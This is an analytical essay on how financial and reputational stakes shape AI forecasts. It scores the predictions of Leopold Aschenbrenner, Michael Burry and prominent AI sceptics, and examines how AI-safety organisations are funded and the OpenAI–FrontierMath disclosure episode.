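The $45 billion figure comes from CNBC. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, calls it "assets", which can include shares bought with borrowed money, while Fortune calls it "capital", which should exclude them. If it was all clients' money, a 67% loss would have left about $15 billion, not $10 billion. If the remaining $10 billion was clients' money, they had about $30 billion before the crash and lost about $20 billion. The AI Daily Brief, a podcast, also puts the fund's size at about $30 billion. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, puts the loss at about $35 billion, the difference between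 the two asset totals. That is probably too high, because assets also shrink when a fund sells shares to repay its lenders. The percentages in the November letter are a better guide to what clients lost.

The filings in the table are 13Fs, which large investment managers must submit to the SEC within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A 13F covers American-listed shares and some options, but not cash, debts, private companies, most foreign shares or short positions (bets that a share will fall, made by selling borrowed shares). The filings therefore omitted the fund's largest private investment, Anthropic. The filing for 30 June was not due until mid-August, by which time Citadel owned much of the portfolio.

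Options add to the confusion because managers report the value of the shares an option covers, not the price they paid for it. A put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, is a bet that the share will fall, but it still adds to the total. IBTimes UK's *Ex-OpenAI Insider Leopold Aschenbrenner Shorts Nvidia and Oracle* reports that the filing behind the $13.7 billion figure included bets against both companies, so part of what looks like enthusiasm for AI shares was a bet that some of them would fall.

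In November, *Nicht schon wieder* (Klotter, 2026) reported that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026. That figure apparently came from a 92% drop in the fund's disclosed holdings. The fund was actually well ahead for the year to September.

### How the essay's forecasts turned out

| Forecast made in June 2024 | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | AI does better on most academic tests and many office tasks | Hit |
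| AI masters GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | Next generation or two of models | Scores rose from about 60% to 94% | Hit |
| Nvidia's revenue exceeds $200 billion | End of 2025 | $216 billion in the year to January 2026 | Hit |
| A big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | None did | Miss |
| AI investment reaches $1 trillion a year | 2027 | The largest companies planned $600–800 billion for 2026 | Not due; on course |
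| AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | AI speeds up research but people still direct it | Not due |
| The American government runs an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Private companies still lead | Not due; little sign of it |
| Superintelligence | End of the decade | – | Not due |

Aschenbrenner's Nvidia forecast is the most impressive. He wrote that bank analysts expected $120–130 billion for 2025, and his forecast was much closer than theirs.

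The forecast that Aschenbrenner got wrong was an extrapolation he had called naive. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July and OpenAI more than $40 billion. It also cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of that, which leaves too little for any other company to have reached $100 billion.

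*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a longer review of the essay, finds that most of his forecasts about technology and energy had come true or were on course by May 2026, including his warning that electricity would limit the building of data centres. Most of his political forecasts had not come true. He expected the US government to tighten its controls on chip exports and bring AI laboratories into a national project, but it loosened the controls and left the laboratories in private hands. The review also notes that someone who read the specialist press and chip makers' presentations could have made many of the successful forecasts.

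His stake does not explain this pattern well, because he was most accurate about computing and electricity, where the fund had the most to gain or lose. The revenue forecast erred in the direction that suited an AI investor, but one error is little evidence of bias.

### Why the fund's returns are a poor test

The fund lost 67% because the shares it held fell while it was deep in debt. Nothing that happened to AI in July 2026 would explain the loss. You and Bye found that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year, to a rate of $105 billion. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stayed near its record while the shares that had recently risen fastest fell sharply. A critic who cites the crash as proof that AGI is far off is therefore mistaken.

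The earlier gains are equally weak evidence that AGI is near. A company that rents out computers profits when customers spend heavily on AI, whether or not the spending leads to AGI. Debt magnified both the gains and the loss. A share price depends on what buyers already expect, so a forecaster can be right about Nvidia's sales and still lose money if other investors expected them too.

Someone can make a correct forecast and still be ruined by betting too much on it. Imagine a game that a player wins 60% of the time, gaining or losing whatever they stake. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, the player would stake 20% of their money each time. A player who stakes 40% slowly loses money in the long run, and one who stakes 80% quickly loses nearly everything. Both lose because they bet too much, even though the odds favour them, so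 their losses aren't evidence that they misjudged the odds.

### Whether the fund makes the forecast more credible

Putting money behind a forecast is a costly signal if the forecaster would lose that money by being wrong. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner Turned an AI Manifesto Into a $13.7 Billion Bet* reports that Aschenbrenner put nearly all his own wealth into the fund. Somebody who privately thought AGI was decades away would be unlikely to do that, so his investment is reasonable evidence against strategic distortion, though not against motivated reasoning, since people can sincerely invest everything they have in a mistaken belief.

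Only his own money counts as this kind of evidence. Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties in 2024, so his savings were probably a small part of the original $225 million. The rest belonged to clients, and a manager can profit from clients' money without sharing equally in their losses. The fund's fees are not public, but hedge funds have traditionally charged about 2% of assets a year and 20% of any profit. On those terms, if $10 billion of clients' money doubled, the manager would earn about $2 billion from the profit share alone. If it halved, the clients would lose $5 billion, while the manager would lose future fees but would not have to repay any of the clients' losses. A manager paid this way has a reason to prefer bold forecasts and large bets.

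Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already described Aschenbrenner as the founder of an AGI investment firm that June, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says the fund launched alongside the essay. He therefore had a reason to impress investors when he published it. If he had started investing only later, the investment could not have influenced the original forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that some of his former OpenAI colleagues saw the fund as repackaged hype.

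Aschenbrenner seems to have believed in rapid progress before he started the fund. He says in the essay that in March 2023 he wrote on his whiteboard that the "takeoff" had started, and he then worked on an OpenAI team whose purpose was to control superintelligence. The only source for the whiteboard story is his own recollection, but his job is a matter of record. As with Legg and Hassabis, his belief probably led to his financial stake.

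Once the fund existed, the stake could still affect what he said. Investors who think shares are cheap usually do better to buy them before telling anyone, but Aschenbrenner had little money to invest until the essay made him famous, so publicity was worth more to him than secrecy. After that, he needed to keep his clients. His July appeal for more money is the clearest example, because he was advising clients on a decision that could help save his fund. He may well have believed the advice, but clients had good reason to discount it.

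### The forecasts he made after the crash

In the November letter, Aschenbrenner moved his forecast for superintelligence from the end of the decade to 2028. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports that he expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. He has just lost most of his clients' money, which gives him an obvious reason to promise them an extraordinary future, but the fund is not accepting new money for now, which weakens that explanation. The letter also cites new evidence from the research organisation METR, which estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because of help from AI.

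He also expects the leading laboratories' combined annualized revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, a forecast that will be easy to check. Reaching that level from $105 billion in August 2026 would require growth of about 5.4-fold a year. The actual rate, according to You and Bye, was 4.7-fold in 2025 and has been 7.5-fold so far in 2026, so the forecast depends on almost unprecedented growth continuing for another year.

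Aschenbrenner wrote that even if he were starting afresh, he would make Anthropic the fund's largest position "by some margin". Besides the shares, he has a family connection to the company through his wife, Avital Balwit, who is chief of staff to Dario Amodei. His view of Anthropic therefore warrants more skepticism than his forecasts for the industry.

### Michael Burry and the bets against AI shares

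Pessimists about AI also hold financial positions. Michael Burry became famous for betting against American mortgages before the financial crisis of 2008. In November 2025, his firm's 13F filing showed put options on Nvidia and the software company Palantir. News reports valued the Palantir bet at $912 million, the filing's figure for the five million shares the options covered. Burry replied that he had paid $9.2 million for the options, about 1% of that. He could not lose more on them than he had paid.

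Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that AI chips would stay useful longer than they really would. Spreading the cost of a $30 billion order over six years instead of three lowers the annual expense from $10 billion to $5 billion. He estimated that the industry would understate such costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Anyone can examine that argument without knowing what he owns, though he stood to gain if other investors accepted it and sold.

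That same month he ended his firm's registration with the SEC and launched a newsletter that costs $379 a year. He now has an interest in keeping subscribers as well as in any investments he holds, and readers mostly have to rely on him to disclose those investments.

Burry's returns are no better a test of his forecasts than Aschenbrenner's are of his. His bets against mortgages lost money for about two years before they paid off, and some clients tried to withdraw. In January 2023 he told his followers to "Sell". Shares rose, and two months later he admitted he had been wrong.

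Investors can bet against AI shares and still expect AI to advance. The traders who targeted Aschenbrenner's holdings in July needed only to expect a forced sale. Aschenbrenner has bet against Nvidia while forecasting superintelligence, and Burry's complaint about chips would be compatible with rapid progress, since better chips make old ones obsolete sooner.

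## Prominent sceptics with companies, books and reputations at stake

Burry doubts the price of AI shares, while many scientists and writers doubt the technology itself. Readers often treat this second group as neutral. By December 2025 Yann LeCun was trying to raise about €500 million. In August, amrithk had written that academics such as LeCun and Gary Marcus could be honest about AI's limits because they were not raising money on promises of AGI.

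### Companies, books and newsletters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and led AI research at Meta for years. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text. His start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is developing "world models" that predict the results of actions. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun was AMI's executive chairman and that the company aimed to raise €500 million (about $586 million). Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. If LeCun owned a tenth of AMI after this funding round, his shares would be worth about $450 million.

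François Chollet created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people but were very hard for AI systems. He left Google in late 2024 and co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Ndea's approach looks more attractive if ordinary LLMs fail, and ARC gets more attention if the leading laboratories compete on it.

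Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, sold an AI company to Uber. The World Economic Forum's profile *Gary Marcus* also lists five books and a post as chief executive of a centre for trustworthy AI. His newsletter had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (2026), he put the most ominous news behind a paywall, with a note thanking those who pay. He has spent about thirty years advocating neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

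Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. Marcus also co-founded Robust.AI, and he cites Brooks in support of his own forecasts about robots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

Other sceptics depend more on an audience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024 and write a newsletter. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025 and present a podcast about AI hype. Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm. According to a *Wired* profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), he also has a popular podcast, a forthcoming book and a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. Zitron told *Wired* that his firm had not lost any business because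 of his attacks on the AI industry.

### How the sceptics' forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: a model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | None | Chatbots answer such questions correctly | Miss |
| LeCun, January 2025: nobody sensible will use LLMs as the central part of an AI system | January 2030 | LLMs are central to the leading systems | Not due |
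| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | None | AI went on to improve enormously | Miss |
| Marcus, January 2025: AI agents will be unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | True of most work except programming | Hit |
| Marcus, January 2025: the value of major AI companies may start to fall | End of 2025 | OpenAI's value more than tripled | Miss |
| Marcus, for 2026: AI will be an issue in the American midterms | November 2026 | Candidates of both parties campaigned on it | Hit |
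| Chollet, June 2024: progress towards AGI has stalled | Immediate | A model did well on his test six months later | Miss |
| Chollet, December 2024: a new version of ARC could keep OpenAI's o3 below 30% | March 2025 | o3 scored about 3% | Hit |
| Brooks, January 2018: no driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area of a big American city before 2032 | End of 2031 | Waymo offers this in San Francisco, with remote human help | Miss, though Brooks disputes it |
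| Brooks, January 2018: no laboratory robot that carries a parcel from van to house before 2025 | End of 2024 | Brooks found no such demonstration | Hit |
| Brooks, January 2018: AI's next big thing "beyond deep learning" emerges between 2023 and 2027 | End of 2027 | LLMs took off in 2023 | Turns on wording |
| Zitron, November 2024: Meta is a dying company | None | Its revenue rose 22% in 2025 | Miss |

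Six of these forecasts were wrong and four were right. As with the laboratory leaders, the sample consists of well-known claims, so it cannot show which group is more accurate. The sceptics' errors all underestimated AI or the companies selling it, while the laboratory leaders' all overestimated progress. Bias from their stakes would produce this pattern, but so would sincere disagreement about the technology.

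### How LeCun and Chollet responded to surprises

LeCun made his claim about the table in a podcast interview. He said no text explains what happens to the object, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Chatbots were answering the question correctly within about a year. LeCun kept his conclusion, and in 2023 he supported it with an argument from probability. If each word an LLM writes has a chance e of sending the answer off course, an answer of n words has a chance of

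(1 − e)ⁿ

of staying correct. With e at 1%, a 500-word answer would be right less than 1% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Neither assumption holds for a model that checks and revises its work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function linked to the prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, LeCun's formula would give the proof about one chance in 36 million of being correct. Lean removes that problem because it rejects faulty steps and the model can then try again. LeCun could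 fairly reply that an LLM with a proof checker is more than an LLM, but the companies he criticises are building such combinations.

Yann LeCun doubted LLMs before he had a stake in that view. According to The Next Web (2026), he was already one of the best-known critics of LLMs while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. His doubts at that time came close to a statement against interest. His public dismissals of extinction risk, however, served Meta's interest because they supported its case for releasing its models freely.

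In a January 2026 interview, LeCun warned the *New York Times* that the industry was heading for a dead end (summarised in NYU, 2026). AMI announced its funding less than two months later. As with Amodei's interviews, the timing is weak evidence that the stake influenced him, because he had been giving the same warning for years. In April he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). The stake is more likely to affect what he says next, because he has accepted a billion dollars to build an alternative and would have a lot to lose by announcing that LLMs were good enough.

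Chollet had similar reasons to resist unwelcome evidence, but he changed his mind in public. When he helped launch a million-dollar ARC competition in June 2024, the organisers said that progress towards AGI had stalled. That December o3 scored 76% on the ARC test, and 88% with much more computing power. Chollet immediately called this a surprising, important advance and told people to update their intuitions about AI. In 2025 he shortened his own timeline for AGI from about ten years to about five.

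He has also replaced the test twice. This keeps ARC in the news, and critics could accuse him of moving the goalposts. But he had said before o3's result that solving ARC would not amount to AGI, and his rule for when to stop is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that rule, AI has progressed rapidly towards AGI. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports that leading models scored below 1% on the third version in March 2026 and that the best scored 70% on the standard setup by November.

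### Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus deserves credit for writing down forecasts with levels of confidence. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* listed seventeen that he held with high confidence, and a year later he counted sixteen of them as correct. Many were very safe, such as the forecasts that copyright lawsuits would continue, that human drivers would remain a large part of the economy, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. If every forecast on such a list has a 95% chance of coming true, a person with no special insight should expect to get about sixteen of the seventeen right.

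His high-confidence total also leaves out the medium-confidence forecast that valuations would fall. On the other hand, it leaves out a correct low-confidence forecast that generative AI would play an important part in a large cyberattack. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations.

Marcus's forecast about agents was more impressive than most of the others because prominent people had predicted the opposite. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport recalls that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, expected agents to start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport found that, outside programming, nothing comparable to the best coding agents appeared that year. An investor or employer who listened to Marcus in January 2025 would have had a more accurate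 picture than one who listened to Benioff.

His financial forecasts are more mixed. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) points to his warnings from 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, with price wars and thin profits. Competition did push prices down, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but the loss was only about 3% of its fast-growing revenue. Few people would call that a dud. On 16 November, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped, noting that shares in the software company Oracle had fallen about 61% since he declared a "peak bubble" in September 2025. He was right about Oracle, but three days later Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the collapse had not spread to every AI company.

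Marcus admits some errors. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI could raise another large sum. He finds it harder to concede that the technology has surprised him. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", then compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer whose victory in 1997 did not lead to much else. He argued that Claude had needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it, as well as Lean and a library of two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years.

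These are reasonable points, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that AI would improve fastest where software can verify the answers. The proof also surprised people who weren't sceptics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

In May 2026, Marcus described the laboratories' use of symbolic tools as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for thirty years (Marcus, 2026). He did say early that neural networks would need such tools, and many researchers disagreed. But if an LLM that uses a proof checker counts as neurosymbolic, he can treat failures as proof that LLMs do not work and successes as proof that his own approach does. To test his theory, he would have to predict what an LLM with ordinary software tools will still be unable to do by a certain date.

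### Brooks's yearly scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he has never changed the original wording. Readers can therefore check his scores against the original forecasts and dispute his scoring.

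His caution about self-driving cars was well founded. He also tracks twenty predictions that car and technology executives made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and he found that none had come true. He admits several failures, including not foreseeing LLMs or the huge number of launches by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

Some of Brooks's scores are generous to himself. He counts LLMs as the next big thing "beyond deep learning", although he explains in the same article that they are built from deep neural networks. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like what he had expected no earlier than 2032, but he does not count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo sometimes chooses where passengers get in and out. Yet in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he agreed to count services with remote help when judging another forecast,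 that fifty big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. The looser definition makes that forecast easier to disprove, which is fair, but he would lose his main defence on San Francisco if he applied it there too.

The format of Brooks's forecasts also helps him, because most of them say that something will happen no earlier than a given year and so are correct if it never happens. He acknowledges this about his forecasts of people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong". He also says his overall error was being a little too optimistic, which is easy for a well-known sceptic to admit because it implies he should have been more sceptical.

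Brooks's company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids. In his scorecard, he praises those robots and predicts that humanoids will remain clumsy and unsafe for years. The company republished the scorecard on its own blog as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*. Brooks does not hide his commercial interest, and his decades of building robots are a good reason to listen to him.

### Doubt without deadlines

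Zitron's record is easy to check because he has made claims about public companies. Luu compared his forecasts with company accounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron had said in November 2024 that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Alphabet's revenue then rose 15% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026, and Meta's growth reached 30%. Luu discloses his own interests, which include index funds, some early investments in start-ups and a failed interview at an AI laboratory.

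When *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his mistakes, he replied that he had learned a lot in the two years since 2024. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, objects that Luu found wrong predictions as late as November 2025. Most of the later predictions Luu saw either had not reached their deadlines or were impossible to disprove. In the *Vanity Fair* interview, Zitron also guessed that LLMs were a $30 billion-a-year industry once you removed "all of the insane financialization". Anthropic alone takes in more than that in six months, but Zitron's qualification would let him dismiss some of that revenue as financialization.

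In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. Companies were slow to adopt agents in 2025, which fits their view. But neither forecast has a firm deadline, so Narayanan and Kapoor risk little by making them.

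Bender became famous for a 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without reference to meaning. A year earlier, she and Alexander Koller had imagined an octopus that learns to imitate human messages but cannot help when someone asks how to fight off a bear. Chatbots now answer such questions sensibly. They could do so without understanding them, so this does not refute Bender's central claim, but a claim that no behaviour could refute does not help forecast what AI will do. After the Riemann proof, Aaronson, who once worked for OpenAI, used her phrase in his headline as a joke, but many readers thought he meant it.

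### How a reputation for doubt can bias a forecast

When a scientist has spent decades on one method and a rival method wins, grant committees begin to favour other work and the expertise of the scientist's former students loses value. Marcus complained in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) that when everyone invests in LLMs, better alternatives get "starved out". He may be right that this slows research, but the competition for funding also means that he and his colleagues benefit when funders lose faith in LLMs.

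Audiences create a different pressure. *Wired* describes Zitron as someone broadcasters call to discuss the bursting of the AI bubble. If he decided there was no bubble, they would call someone else. Suppose twenty experts doubt AI and fifteen of them change their minds. Programmes that want one sceptic and one enthusiast can still choose a sceptic from the remaining five, so viewers will see the same balance as before. Choosing guests this way can therefore hide a large shift in expert opinion, even if every guest is sincere.

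Changing one's mind in public is also riskier for a well-known sceptic than for an unknown one. Subscribers may feel betrayed, and opponents will quote the old articles. A sceptic can avoid that risk by narrowing the original claim from "deep learning is hitting a wall" to "pure scaling has not produced AGI", which is how Marcus (2025) put it in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The narrower claim was true, and he had been making versions of it for years. But readers who remembered the 2022 headline had expected much less from AI than it went on to achieve.

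In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus rejects the journalist Casey Newton's remark that it is fun to be an AI sceptic. But people can be reluctant to give up a role that has made them well known, even if it is unpleasant.

### What sceptics can say in reply

The sceptics discussed here, except perhaps LeCun, can fairly say that they earn little compared with the people they criticise. If 5% of Marcus's 50,000 subscribers paid $80 a year, he would receive $200,000, while Amodei's shares in Anthropic were worth about $20 billion at its flotation, 100,000 times as much. But Thompson measures a stake by the standards of the profession, and $200,000 is a large sum for most academics. The comparison also leaves out reputation, which a professor may value as highly as a founder values shares.

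The sceptics can also say that their views came before their financial or professional stakes, and the record strongly supports this. Marcus set out the weaknesses of neural networks in a 2001 book, Chollet published ARC more than five years before he co-founded Ndea, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Bender co-wrote, appeared four years before her book with Hanna. The same was true of Legg and Hassabis, but a stake acquired later can still stop people from abandoning a belief.

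Finally, sceptics can argue that their mistakes do less harm. A laboratory leader who is wrong about AGI may waste hundreds of billions of dollars, while a professor who is wrong may only be mocked. That is a good reason to hold the leader to a stricter standard, but not to think the professor's forecast is more accurate. A forecaster who suffers little for being wrong also has less incentive to be careful. Sceptics' mistakes can do harm too. A government that believed in 2022 that deep learning had hit a wall would have had no reason to prepare for AI agents that can break into computer networks.

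## Safety organisations and forecasters who live on grants

Organisations that work on AI risk may lose donors if they decide that the danger is small or distant, just as a well-known sceptic may lose readers by deciding that AI is advancing quickly. Critics therefore accuse these organisations of making the danger look large and near. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made an early version of this charge in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam".

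### Taylor's argument and the replies

Taylor argued that money and fear push forecasts of AGI towards early dates. Her main example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, but it failed. In the 1980s, fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project prompted American companies and the Defense Department to start their own programmes. The Japanese project then missed most of its goals. Taylor also thought that AI researchers unfairly dismissed critics such as Marcus by asking what method they would use instead, which excludes anyone who believes that nobody has a workable method yet.

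Taylor's sharpest complaint was about secrecy. An organisation she did not name expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. This meant outsiders could not check the forecast. She blamed motivated reasoning and did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying. She accepted that AGI might still arrive within 20 years.

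The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write an AI forecast, made the best reply. He thought somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures to predict late dates. Examples of bias towards early dates are weak evidence that this bias is the stronger one, because a critic could find them either way. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating.

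Taylor answered that she could not honestly have written the opposite essay, but another commenter offered some material for it. In 2019 most prominent researchers said AGI was far away, and many worried that talk of early dates would damage the field's credibility and funding when the excitement ended. Academics therefore had a professional incentive to favour late dates. Years later, one sceptic from the discussion conceded that people who promoted AI in 2019 had been right that it was underrated, whatever their incentives.

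The commenters also suggested that forecasters could partly address the problem of secrecy by publishing their probabilities and stating how much of their confidence depends on reasons they will not reveal.

### Who pays for the work

By late 2023 the charge had become political, and opponents of regulation could describe warnings of extinction as the product of a funded network. In October, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, was paying for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* accepted that people who warned of extinction might be sincere, but argued that large companies were exploiting them to get rules that would burden small rivals.

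Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and publishes forecasts, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022. They total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. The latest, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner also gave Epoch $200,000 for a new benchmark.

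Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2025 the fund recommended $34.3 million in grants, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The figures come from SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and include sums that depended on other donors matching them.

| Recipient | What it does | Recommended in 2025 |
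|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts AGI | $2,035,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Polls the public and campaigns | $1,635,000 |
| MIRI | Campaigns against building superintelligence | $1,607,000 |
| A technology and security centre at RAND | Advises governments | $1,022,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports journalists | $783,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-leaning technology think tank | $777,000 |
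| Metaculus | Pools users' forecasts | $750,000 |
| METR | Tests AI models | $548,000 |

The critics are right that a few donors support forecasters, testers, campaigners and journalists, so these groups are not entirely independent sources when they agree. The people who choose the grants also belong to the field. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, sat on SFF's main panel in 2025. That panel recommended $46,000 for MIRI, and another panel, which included Mowshowitz, recommended $1.56 million. The split suggests that SFF kept MIRI's leaders away from their own grant, but people with similar beliefs still made the decision.

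The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million. With that much money, the institute does not need an alarming forecast to fund its next year of work, although its mission still gives it a stake in such forecasts.

A shared funder does not show that the funder bought anyone's opinion. Donors who fear AI naturally support people who already fear it, so selection could explain the agreement. If the funders also wanted their grantees to exaggerate, they should avoid paying for evidence that the danger is small or far off. Open Philanthropy paid for a good deal of it:

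- In 2023 it held an essay contest about AI risk. Both first prizes of $50,000 went to sceptical essays, one of which argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.
- It helped pay for a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Specialists in AI risk put it at 3%.
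- Epoch published Ege Erdil's "The case for multi-decade AI timelines" in April 2025, the month in which it received an $8.5 million grant.

These examples are evidence against the claim that people must be alarmed about AI to get grants. Funders may still prefer applicants who are, since the prizes were tiny compared with the grants to organisations that want AI development to slow down.

### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

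Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at the company since 2025. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was then at OpenAI.

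A donor with Anthropic shares gains from optimism about AI and loses from strict regulation. A charity that wanted to please such a donor would forecast rapid progress and be lenient towards Anthropic. Critics of the safety movement usually assume the opposite bias, that its funding encourages alarm.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's progress as its main evidence for an early date and called for an industry-wide pause, which would hurt one of the project's own funders. Tallinn himself signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, gave Anthropic only a C+ in its July 2025 safety index, though that was the highest grade any company received.

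Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 greatly raised the sums involved. At the flotation price, a donor who owned one thousandth of the company would have shares worth about $1.5 billion, more than 40 times what SFF recommended in 2025. The shares used to be hard to value or sell, but they now have a public price, and early investors can use them to fund grants once any restrictions on selling expire. Selling will reduce donors' conflict of interest, because the grant budgets of those who keep the shares will depend on one AI company's share price.

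Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth and could become even larger donors. Together they held about $140 billion of shares at the flotation price. If they gave away half, and 0.1% of that went to AI safety groups each year, those groups would receive $70 million a year, twice SFF's total for 2025. A charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even before it is offered a grant.

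### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Sometimes the money comes directly from a laboratory. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch announced in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

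Few people noticed until January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong. Six mathematicians who had written problems told a Stanford doctoral student that they had not known OpenAI would have access that other laboratories lacked. Most were unsure whether they would have contributed if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about its partnership with OpenAI. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until about the time OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

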